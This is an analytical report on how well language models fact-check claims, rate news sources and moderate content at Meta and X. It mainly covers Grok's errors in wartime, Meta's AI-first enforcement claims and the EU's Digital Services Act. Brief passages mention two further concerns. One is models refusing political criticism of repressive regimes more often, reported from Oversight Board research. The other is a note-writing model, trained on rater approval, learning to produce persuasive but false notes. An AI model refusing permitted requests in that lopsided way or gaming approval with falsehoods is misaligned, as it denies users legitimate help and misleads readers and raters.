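| Curated summaries of fact-checks | from +0.26 (Llama 3.2 3B) to +0.66 (GPT-4o mini) |

The team built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles to serve as curated evidence, and software retrieved the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90. Without them, it scored 0.27, according to Stanford's own account of the work, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The average improvement across models was 233%, largely because the starting scores were low.

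The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could recognise the summary that matched a claim and copy its rating. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the right article was among the top six 98% of the time. This ability is useful because false claims come back for years and readers rarely find the old fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it doesn't show that a model can weigh evidence on a claim that no one has checked.

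Live search sometimes worked in a similar way. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The paper calls the gains from search moderate, which understates GPT-4o's rise of 0.50 and doesn't fit the Gemini results. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, so a "search" label doesn't guarantee that a product will cite sources.

The two GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited individual source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN also appeared often. Nearly 99% of the rated sources were generally credible on NewsGuard's scale. The mix leaned left, even with PolitiFact removed, based on a measure that counts a site as left if Democrats shared links to it on Twitter more than Republicans did. The lean could come from the models,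 the search engines behind them, or a real difference in which outlets publish checkable reporting, but the study doesn't show which. Whatever the cause, conservative readers may distrust the models' answers.

The team's main caveat is that its results may not apply to breaking news, because most of the claims were old by the time of the test and answers to them had long been available on the web.

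Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure that advantage on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts and web evidence. They worked out when each page of evidence first appeared and compared a model's accuracy with and without the pages that came after the claim. Accuracy was 78.2% with the earlier pages alone and 84.4% with all the pages. About half of the gap was strict hindsight, and the rest arose because many claims had little or no dated early evidence. On a second collection, where few pages postdated the claims, the gap disappeared.

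A model can also gain hindsight from its training. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, to judge 2,554 of the claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names masked. It recognised 42% of the true claims in the first round and 13% in the second. For example, it was certain that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, but certain of the opposite when the country and the disease were masked. Missing names could lower the score by making claims harder to check, but a control model whose training ended before the events showed the opposite change, which suggests that Qwen had been recalling how the events turned out.

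Overall accuracy barely reflected the change, falling from 71.0% to 67.8%. A program that always answered "false" would have scored 67.9%, because that share of the claims was false.

### While the story is still moving

During the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The uploader presented it as Tel Aviv's airport and challenged people to ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

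DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, compared the replies in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published that month. Until a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. The figure was 34% including replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Some replies also described text reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Someone who asked once had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting a wrong answer, and nothing in the reply would have indicated that it was wrong.

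Good sources can make an error worse. Grok said that a second fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real, and cited reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they covered the war in general and couldn't establish where the footage came from. Grok had found and selected good sources but went wrong in comparing the claim with them.

Grok didn't fail on every claim. DFRLab read more than 170 replies about a viral claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, and all of them said that Grok could not verify it. These are a few prominent cases out of nearly 130,000 posts about the war, so they can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

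The note improved Grok's replies about the airport video. Grok began citing it within about a minute of its earliest known appearance and did so 67 times, though some later replies still called the video real. In effect, the note gave Grok's live search curated evidence to draw on. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, but notes took much longer. Among the queried posts that ended up with a visible note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7% had one before that question. Most queried posts never got a note.

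A newer test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found the same weakness. In February 2026, the charity began asking several models a neutral question about each false claim just before publishing its own article, and again afterwards. By late August it had reported 39 major errors from the first five months of the test, made by Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, but answered correctly once the article was out. Two Gemini models gave wrong answers about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, even after the article on it was published. In another case, Grok dropped a false statement about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but its new answer wrongly stated that he wasn't the mayor.

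OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developers' interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to posts when it could have sent the images. Both points are fair, and the second matters because so many of the test claims involved fake pictures. Google objected that the models were out of date and said its consumer product debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact got in touch, by which time the fact-checks were presumably online. The retest is therefore relevant to the second round of questions, while Full Fact's criticism was mainly about the first. Full Fact's figure of 39 is also a count of errors, not a rate, and a fact-checking charity has an interest in finding that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers.

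NPR's experiment seems more favourable to chatbots. Its 30 questions covered false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. In results published on 30 August 2026, chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini debunked the story about three-quarters of the time on average. They left users exposed to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the search engines. However, most of these stories were weeks or months old and NewsGuard had already written about them, whereas Full Fact asked its first round of questions before publishing its own article. The two results are compatible if chatbots are good at finding an existing debunking but poor at checking a claim without one.

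*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can decline to judge a claim until there is enough evidence, using 737 news events from November 2025. The 22 models received the evidence available three days before an event made headlines, on the day, and three days after. Human reviewers decided what each batch of evidence could support. They judged 3,698 of the 4,392 claims impossible to settle from the earliest batch, and the stronger models often correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient. The best performer overall, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 72.4%.

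This is encouraging, but the early batch is easier than it looks. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would get 84% of it right. There is usually no evidence about an event three days before it happens, and admitting ignorance then is easier than doubting a convincing video during a war, when there is plenty of evidence and some of it is fake.

Chatbots can give outdated answers even to settled questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave an old figure as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

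### Rating the source instead of the claim

When nobody has checked a claim, a reader can still consider how reliable its publisher is. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can judge this. The study used the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Six models labelled each site "reliable" or "unreliable" without being given a definition of either word. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.

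The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. Some did much worse on the reliable sites, where GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The pattern was similar for 916 sites that a second rating organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, had also graded. Models often agreed with it on more than 90% of the high- and low-credibility sites, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

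Nearly half of the sites in the test were unreliable, so a model that rejects sites too readily would look more accurate there than where unreliable sites are rarer. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 outlets are unreliable, and that a model catches 95 of them and wrongly rejects 32% of the other 900. It will reject 383 outlets, about three-quarters of them reliable.

Among the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models also mistakenly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training text, where right-wing vocabulary and misinformation often occur together, rather than to partisan preference.

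To find out how the models reached their ratings, Loru and colleagues asked each one which words on a homepage had decided its rating. For unreliable sites, the models often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable ones, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often listed "local news". Summaries of what the sites covered differed much less between reliable and unreliable sites, which suggests that the models were responding to tone and framing. The listed words, like a chain of thought, may not be what produced the rating, so this evidence is indirect.

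In the second test, the team gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. So the models were probably mostly recalling each site's reputation rather than assessing the site itself.

Recall has some merit as a way to rate a source. Professional fact-checkers often leave an unfamiliar site almost at once to find out what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. A model that has learned an outlet's reputation from its training data has something like the results of that search, but they are as old as the data and come without references.

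Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text replaces verification. They contrast the models with people, who they say reason about content and context. Their own experiment doesn't clearly support this contrast. Fifty volunteers in Rome and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure on Italian news sites, choosing criteria and then reading the homepage and up to two articles. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the volunteers' ratings were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site, but they also rejected many reliable ones, including 77% of those that the volunteers trusted. Both groups ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. Loru and colleagues interpret this as probable deliberation in the people and word association in the model, but the experiment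 didn't measure either.

For a well-known outlet, then, a correct rating is useful even if the model reached it for the wrong reason, and it is probably better than an untrained reader's guess. The reason matters when it no longer predicts whether a site is reliable. If the site in the Ebola example, which looked like a local newspaper, was set up last month, the model has no reputation to recall, and the site's "local news" banner is one of the features that models associated with reliability. If a propagandist bought an established outlet, a model trained on data from before the sale would still associate it with its old reputation. Publishers who learn which words raise a rating can also add them to their homepage without improving their editorial standards. The study's sites all had a NewsGuard rating already, so its agreement figures are little evidence of how well models handle cases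 like these.

An outlet may also want to contest its rating. If it fails NewsGuard's criterion on corrections, it can start publishing them. But if a model rates it poorly because its homepage resembles those of unreliable outlets, an honest editor has no specific fault to correct.

### The missing "true"

Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok, a tenth of those that matched phrases such as "is this true". Grok rated 19,042 of the posts people asked about as either true or false, and 51.4% of them as true, so the posts people doubted were about as likely to be accurate as false.

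Human correction systems rarely tell readers that a claim is true. Professional fact-checkers rated 8% of claims true in a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations between 1995 and 2025. The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. On X, volunteers can write a Community Note saying that a post is not misleading, but under its rules X never displays these notes under posts. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample.

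The 51.4% share of "true" verdicts is based on Grok's own judgments, so it includes Grok's mistakes, although an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When Perplexity, another chatbot, judged a sample of the same posts, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. About a quarter of the requests looked rhetorical or contained no real question, and excluding them raised the share of "true" verdicts slightly, to 53.2%.

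Fact-checkers have limited time, and a false rumour about a vaccine does more harm than doubt about a true football score, so they have good reason to focus on claims that may be false. A low share of "true" verdicts reflects that choice and doesn't mean that they judge unfairly. The problem is what their audience can infer from that low share.

The absence of a note is almost worthless as evidence that a post is accurate. The system can't mark a post as true, so accurate posts and unexamined ones both appear without a note. In the sample, a visible note appeared under 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Among the posts with no visible note, Grok judged about 52.8% true, compared with 51.4% of all the posts.

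Readers can also make the opposite mistake and become suspicious of everything. If nearly every claim that reaches a fact-checker turns out to be false, a reader may reasonably learn to treat any doubtful claim as false. That lowers belief in true and false items alike, so the reader gets no better at telling them apart. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles in which people were already worse at recognising true news than false news, so a system that only debunks neglects the kind of news readers misjudge more often.

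Models can pick up the same bias. A chatbot that relies on fact-checkers' archives will find many debunkings and few confirmations, so the closest match for a true claim may well be an article about a similar false one. Test collections have this bias too, as the AVeriTeC results for the program that always answers "false" showed.

The imbalance isn't inevitable. Wisconsin Watch, a newsroom that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. X says it plans to make notes eligible for display when they confirm that a post is accurate, and Wack and Warren suggest holding these to the same standard of evidence and agreement as other notes. They also warn that a post can state a fact correctly and still mislead, and that an "accurate" badge would make such a post more misleading.

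## Replacing reviewers at Meta and the human review that remains

During 2025 and 2026, Meta gave language models a large share of the moderation decisions it used to pay people to make. The models' mistakes remove harmless posts from Facebook or Instagram or leave threats up, whereas Grok's mistakes about claims mislead the people who asked.

### The announcement and its test

Meta never had people review everything. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), the company chose which posts would get no human review partly by how likely they were to pose a serious threat and to go viral. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, complained that Meta did not even evaluate the group's reports of hateful posts. By May 2025, Meta was relying more on AI to enforce its rules, according to WYSU (2025), a US public radio station.

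On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Moderators at vendors such as Accenture review posts for Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new systems as large language models.

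In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same day, Meta promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all of its tests. Meta didn't define the phrase, but it seems to mean that a model decides most cases and people handle the exceptions.

The difficulty of the test depends on what the model has to beat. Meta mentions its "existing systems", its "current methods of content enforcement" and its "most experienced reviewers", and these set different standards. The existing systems include older classifiers, which a language model could outperform while still doing worse than a careful person. The experienced reviewers probably supply the reference labels, because somebody's verdict has to count as right. If so, a model passes by agreeing with these reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers and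 classifiers do, and it can't score higher than the experienced reviewers.

Meta published early results for a few kinds of violation:

| Area | Meta's result | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many legitimate messages the system stopped |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations as reviewers caught, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The number of mistakes on either side |
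| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports | Whether impersonation fell as much as reports did |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views | How many honest ads the system rejected |

These are good results if they hold up, and several involve tasks that suit software. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might think each change harmless on its own, but the system flagged the combination as a takeover. None of the published results covers hate speech, satire or political argument, where a ruling often depends on who is speaking and why.

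Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it gives no accuracy figure for any of them. Tonneau and colleagues found GPT-5.1 and older classifiers particularly weak on hate speech in non-European languages, so a model may work in a language but not apply the rules well.

### The decisions Meta keeps for people

People at Meta still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make what the company calls the most complex and high-impact decisions. Meta's two examples are reports to law enforcement and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled.

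Meta says in its March announcement that people "play a key role" in these appeals, but on its more detailed page from the same month it says that people make the final decision. The second promise is much stronger, because a person who approves a model's recommendation on every appeal arguably plays a key role without deciding much.

Neither page promises that a person will decide an appeal over a single post. Meta says only that users can still appeal. It also doesn't list disabling an account among the decisions reserved for people, so a model could disable an account without any person looking at the case until the owner appeals.

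A person or a system also has to identify the complex cases. If a model does this, its confidence may be a poor guide, as Jev's was on the Reddit comments.

### From half of the requests to nine in ten

According to *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a June 2026 Financial Times report, language models replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests at Meta in 2025, and the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

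The figure of one half covers all the requests, while the 90% covers only certain types of content, so the overall share could end the year well below 90%. The requests were also probably harder than average, because older software already removed many obvious violations on its own and people reviewed much of what was left.

The report also seems to conflict with Meta's March announcement, which said the company was "experimenting" with the new systems. By then, models had already taken over half of the review requests. The two accounts could both be accurate if those models had passed earlier tests, or if Meta uses "AI-first enforcement" only for something more extensive. Meta's public description doesn't make clear which decisions had to pass the test.

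The Financial Times reports that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that workers at contractors whose contracts Meta doesn't renew would be the first to lose work. Employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejects these criticisms.

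At the same time, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. Models often disagree about the same post, so testing Gemini wouldn't establish how Muse Spark performs. A careful rollout would include repeating the tests after the switch, in every language and policy area.

### What 13% fewer mistakes means

Meta's main evidence comes from its own tests. It says that, on average, its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations. Infobae points out that the available accounts don't explain how the tests worked, what counted as an error or which languages they covered, and that no independent party has verified the results.

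The Decoder gave the two figures in its summary of the June report. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave the Guardian the same figures in November as the results of its "latest tests". Perhaps new tests produced the same numbers, or perhaps Meta was repeating the old ones. Meta hasn't said which model the figures describe.

A 13% reduction in mistakes doesn't show how many remain. If people make a million removals and 10% are wrong, the reduction lowers the number of wrong removals from 100,000 to 87,000. If only 1% are wrong, it lowers the number from 10,000 to 8,700. A removal in the first case is still ten times as likely to be wrong as one in the second.

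A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrong removals, because Meta also wants to enforce its rules in more languages and catch more violations. If the 13% is a reduction in mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes rises once Meta makes over about 15% more decisions than before (1 / 0.87 ≈ 1.15). The extra enforcement may still be worth it, especially against scams.

An average can also improve while some users get worse decisions. In this invented example, people are wrong 5% of the time in every language:

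| | Share of decisions | People's error rate | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 80% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Other languages | 20% | 5% | 7.75% |
| All languages | 100% | 5% | 4.35% |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 55% more in the smaller languages. Its results could vary in a similar way across types of violation. Meta reports over 60% fewer mistakes on adult solicitation. If that test is comparable with the ones behind the 13% average, the reduction must be smaller than 13% for some other violations, and the models may make more mistakes than people on some of them.

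Meta does publish one absolute figure, an estimate in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content users produced in a quarter. It calls this "enforcement precision", but divides by everything users posted instead of by its removals. At 0.1%, Meta would wrongly remove 100 million of every 100 billion posts. If it removed a billion of those 100 billion in all, one removal in ten would be wrong. The true number may be much lower, since Meta gives only an upper limit, but users whose posts are removed can't work out from this figure how likely it is that Meta made a mistake.

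The same report shows how much Meta's estimates depend on the people who provide the reference labels. The estimated share of Instagram views that were of content containing nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, which altered how they labelled the sample. The increase of around half is much larger than the 13% or 10% that Meta reports for its models.

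Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If the model that measures violations makes the same mistakes as the model that enforces the rules, those mistakes won't appear in the error count. Regular checks by people who don't know how either model classified a post would reveal the problem.

### What staff and monitoring groups report

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published accounts from anonymous Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" and said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Summaries differ on how much the teams shrank. Harrison Dupré writes that some were left at two-thirds or half of their former size. Infobae puts them at half or a third, which matches the cuts of "half or two-thirds" in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*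 (2026).

Employees also described trouble getting mistakes fixed. One looked for colleagues to discuss an issue with, but Meta had disbanded their teams. Another said that even users who knew someone at the company struggled to reach a person who could help with a complicated case.

One of their arguments is that a model can spread a mistake faster than a human reviewer. A reviewer who misunderstands a new slang word makes the mistake only in her own queue, where a colleague may notice it, but a model can repeat it within hours on every post that contains the word, in every country. Meta's own report describes a related case, in which an ordinary software bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

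Employees tend to see the models' failures, because people bring them those cases, and staff whose colleagues have lost their jobs may dislike the replacement. Their accounts therefore can't show that the models make more mistakes than human reviewers did. The accounts are better evidence about whether users can find someone to correct a mistake, since employees know which teams still exist. Employees could also be right about nuance in smaller languages even if Meta is right about average performance.

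Repro Uncensored, an NGO that tracks online censorship of groups working on gender, health and justice, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026, but press reports disagree about how many were on Meta's platforms. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* treats all 657 as takedowns on Meta. Infobae, relying on Tech Times's description of the group's report, gives 657 incidents in 44 countries, 514 of them (78%) on Meta's platforms. The lower figure seems more likely, because it comes with a breakdown and a journalist could easily have attributed the whole total to Meta by mistake.

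Even 514 incidents in six months is far more than the 210 that Repro Uncensored reported for 2025. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published the 210 figure before that year had ended. That figure counted account removals and severe restrictions affecting the movements that Repro Uncensored follows, up from 81 in 2024. The newer total may cover a wider range of incidents, and more people may have learned where to report them. Meta denied in 2025 that there was an escalating trend.

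These counts are not error rates. Some of the removals may have been correct, human reviewers may have made some of the wrong ones, and most users who lose a post never contact an NGO. Users who lose an account have more reason to contact one. *Quarterly Report April* (2026), from the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, lists 70 suspensions and only 21 removals of content.

Of 296 cases in which the user had reportedly appealed, Repro Uncensored could document a reply in only 98. Some of the other users may have received a reply without telling the group. Nobody knows whether a person or a machine wrote the documented replies.

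Harmful content that stays up gets less attention in these accounts. Harrison Dupré notes that Futurism had found AI-generated videos of child abuse that Meta failed to remove even after users reported them. It isn't clear whether a model or a person judged those reports. Either way, restoring every wrongly removed post would fix only part of the problem.

### What the Oversight Board asked for

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions independently. Within days of the March announcement, the Board's four co-chairs responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour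 and coded language, and that mistakes during a fast-moving crisis could be disastrous.

The co-chairs wanted regular audits of real performance, retraining with human involvement, and publication of Meta's test results across different cultures and conflict zones. They didn't ask Meta to keep a person on every case, but they insisted on independent oversight whether people or models make the decisions. This seems right, since secrecy about how well reviewers performed also makes "13% fewer mistakes than humans" hard to interpret.

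MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that research the Board published in July found popular models refused to generate political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. The research tested what models write, so it doesn't establish that they would remove a dissident's post, but it gives Meta a reason to test whether they would.

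The Board made its most detailed criticism on 4 June 2026, in its first case about a whole account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. He had posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and the Board agreed with Meta's decision to disable his account permanently.

But Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. The journalist knew people at Meta, who raised her complaint with internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed a post that insulted her but left up the two bullseye images. It acted on the images only after the complaint was raised again. The Oversight Board points out that someone without her contacts would not have had this recourse.

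This happened in 2025, and nothing in the decision shows that a language model missed the threats. People missed them during the first internal review. The case therefore supports better human review for the hardest complaints but is weak evidence that human review in general is safer than a model.

The rules were also unclear. According to one of Meta's pages, a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, it takes ten. Instagram doesn't use temporary suspensions, and the only restriction it imposes before disabling an account is to stop the owner from broadcasting live. The Board thought Meta's AI assistant might help explain the rules to users. Meta would have to fix the contradiction first, or the assistant could give different users different answers.

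More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for the case. Many people wrote that they couldn't appeal, or that software alone seemed to have decided their appeal. Others said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing of the kind. These commenters chose to write in and the Board didn't investigate each complaint, but their accounts of losing friends, customers and income show how a false accusation can harm people.

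The Board recommended that platforms give detailed reasons for disabling an account, disclose the role of automation, let users explain their appeal in writing and prioritise human review in "edge cases". MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* also describes a proposed dashboard where users could see their violations and AI's role in moderating their posts. Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the recommendations.

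Human review of edge cases might not help someone whom Meta has wrongly accused of posting child abuse material, because the case looks clear-cut if the model is confident. A rule based on the severity of the penalty, rather than the model's uncertainty, would send that appeal to a person.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

When companies automate a decision, they often cite appeals as the safeguard. The effect of appeals depends on how many people use them and how well somebody judges each one.

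In an invented example, a platform wrongly removes 50,000 posts. Users appeal 10% of those removals, or 5,000, and the platform reverses 60% of the removals they appeal, or 3,000. It has corrected 6% of its mistakes, and 47,000 posts remain down. In general:

share of mistakes corrected = share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Even perfect reviewers could correct only 10% of the mistakes in this example, because nobody appealed the other 90%. If twice as many users appealed, with the same 60% success rate, 12% would be corrected. Clearly telling users that Meta removed their post, why, and how to appeal may therefore correct more mistakes than improving the review of the appeals Meta already gets.

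The example is also a good argument for replacement. If a model really makes 13% fewer mistakes on the same posts, it wrongly removes 43,500, so 6,500 users never have to appeal, more than twice the 3,000 whose posts were restored on appeal. A company with a fixed budget might protect more users by improving its first decisions than by hiring more people for appeals.

But that calculation counts every mistake equally. Wrongly disabling an account that someone uses to run a business matters more than wrongly removing a joke, and the account owner is probably more likely to appeal. Appeals also take time. If a platform restores a post about an election after the vote, the reversal counts as a correction but does the author little good.

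The company can also use appeals to find moderation errors. Several successful appeals over the same phrase can show that a model misclassifies posts containing it, and fixing that would also help users who never complained. But appeals against removals are of almost no use for finding threats or scams that the model wrongly left up.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to let a model make the first decision, but they must publish information about automated moderation, explain individual decisions and involve humans to some degree when users complain.

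Article 15 requires platforms to report publicly on how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and any safeguards. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by each official EU language. Meta's global claim of 13% fewer mistakes lacks this kind of information, although the requirement doesn't cover languages outside the EU's official ones.

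The value of a published error rate depends on how the company measures it. Suppose the 50,000 wrong removals in the example came from a million removals, a true error rate of 5%. If the company counted only the 3,000 removals it reversed on appeal, it would report 0.3%. Making appeals harder would then lower the reported error rate without preventing any mistakes.

Meta switched its wider transparency reports from quarterly to half-yearly in 2026 to match its EU reporting, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). That gives outsiders fewer chances to see what changes during the transition.

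Article 17 generally requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law involved, the ways to challenge it and, where relevant, the platform's use of automated means. Quietly hiding a harmless post, as Meta's employees described, would fall under this duty. But "automated means" can refer to a word filter or a language model, so the user might still not learn which kind of system made the decision.

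Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain for free through the platform's own system. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so the right would cover a journalist who had reported a threat. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

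This goes further than Meta's general promise about disabled accounts, because it gives a user in Lyon who complains about one removed post the right to a decision that isn't solely automated. It doesn't cover a user in Nairobi, who has whatever appeal process Meta chooses to provide.

It is less clear how much a person must do to satisfy Article 20(6). A reviewer might examine the post, the context and the user's explanation before deciding, or she might have twenty seconds to approve a model's recommendation. The second arrangement could involve a person without giving the user an independent judgement. Useful evidence would include how often reviewers overrule the model, how long they spend on a complaint, and whether they decide before or after seeing its recommendation.

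### When the reviewers who trained the models leave

According to heise online, Meta trained the models that are replacing human reviewers partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Each decision applies a written rule to a particular post, so it records how reviewers handled details the rule didn't specify.

Past decisions also helped Jev in Mazzoni and Failla's tests. Meta already has a huge archive of these decisions, so the models won't suddenly lose that advantage when reviewers leave, but the archive will get older.

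Somebody still has to decide how the rules apply to unfamiliar cases. If Meta trains the next model on the current model's rulings, it risks adding mistakes to the training data, which would then appear to confirm them. A second model may catch some of these mistakes, but it won't reliably catch the ones it also makes.

Keeping people only for appeals would also skew the examples available for training models. Reviewers would mostly judge removals that users contested, so they would see few of the threats that models wrongly left up and none of the removals that users didn't appeal. Training on these decisions could help a model avoid one kind of false positive while teaching it little about what it misses.

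Fewer reviewers could still produce better examples. Meta plans to strengthen an internal team of experts in its rules, and fifty careful decisions by them may be more useful than several hundred hurried ones by contractors. Meta would have to give these experts appeals and also ordinary posts, including ones its models left up, and have them judge each post before they see the model's decision.

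Random sampling makes it practical to measure a model's error rate, at least in a single language. If 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, checking 10,000 of them would estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, leaving aside the reviewers' own mistakes. Ten reviewers spending thirty seconds on each decision could do this in little more than a working day. The same check in a hundred languages would cover a million decisions and take more than 8,000 hours, with reviewers who know each language well enough to recognise a joke. Rare violations, such as threats, would need larger or more targeted samples because a random sample might contain very few of them.

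## Community Notes on X, where models write and people decide

Meta has given models a growing share of its moderation decisions and leaves the exceptions to people. On X, by contrast, models write many of the Community Notes, and volunteers decide which ones appear under posts.

Until September 2025, only people could submit notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight automated accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

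### The proposal of 2025

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes that both people and models write notes but only people rate them. All notes would enter the same pool and have to pass the same test, whoever wrote them. The paper argues that readers' trust in a note depends more on who approved it than on who drafted it.

Models can search quickly, compare many sources and write a neutral paragraph at almost no cost, but people are better at handling breaking news and obscure subjects, and at guessing how others will understand a post. Li and colleagues also wanted to train models on people's ratings of notes. A developer would build a second model to predict how different kinds of rater would react to a note, then reward the writing model for notes with a high predicted score.

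The paper acknowledges several risks. A model that learns to win approval may write persuasive but false notes that cite an impressive set of sources. Volunteers may stop writing if software does it faster. Notes may drift towards one bland, inoffensive style, and raters may get more notes than they can read. Three of the paper's authors worked on Community Notes at X, which adopted much of the plan within months.

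### Why a majority isn't enough

A rater marks a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The core of the scoring model predicts the rating r that user u will give to note n:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this user is compared with other users.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
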